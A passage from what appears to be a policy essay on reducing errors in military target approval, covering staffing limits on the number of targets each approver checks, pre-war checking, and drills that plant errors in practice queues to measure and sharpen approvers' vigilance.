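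Kimball also wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would leave more time for doubts. Whether that weakens deterrence depends on how much of a country's force would survive a first strike. A country can wait if it trusts its submarines to survive, but it will not want to if it fears losing most of its missiles on the ground.

### Limiting the number of targets

Approvers can't use evidence, however good, if they have no time to read it. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can check 48 targets in an eight-hour shift. To check 1,000 targets once in 24 hours, a command would need 21 people each working one such shift, whereas CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had one person. If three people had to check each target, the command would need 63.

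A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can manage these numbers, so a limit on volume need not slow the campaign. A command could set the limit per approver and raise the total by adding staff. Ten minutes may be too short if the check includes searching maps and business listings. At 30 minutes per check, checking each target just once takes 63 people.

Much of this work could also happen before a war. Checking the Minab entry in 2025, for example, would not have delayed anybody. The objection that limits would slow the response applies mainly to targets that appear during the fighting, such as a launcher that may soon drive away.

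### Drills with planted errors

A command that adopts any of these measures could test it by planting errors in practice queues, as Bunn's proposal for guards suggests. With 60 planted errors, a measured miss rate of 20 percent is accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to show whether approvers miss twice as many errors in groups as they do alone.

The practice drills should include both obvious errors, such as a truck with a visible drill on it, and hidden ones, in which everything in the folder carries the same false label. Otherwise a chain with one source could score well and still fail as the chain at Minab did. The drills should also include justified targets that look suspicious, so that an approver can't pass by refusing everything.

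Planted errors may improve checking as well as measure it. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people overlook rare objects. In 2007, they found that short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

Planting errors in live queues as well as in drills would be risky, because a planted target that everyone approved could reach a real crew, much as NORAD's test data reached live displays in November 1979. It would make the test more realistic, though, since approvers behave differently when they know they are in a drill.
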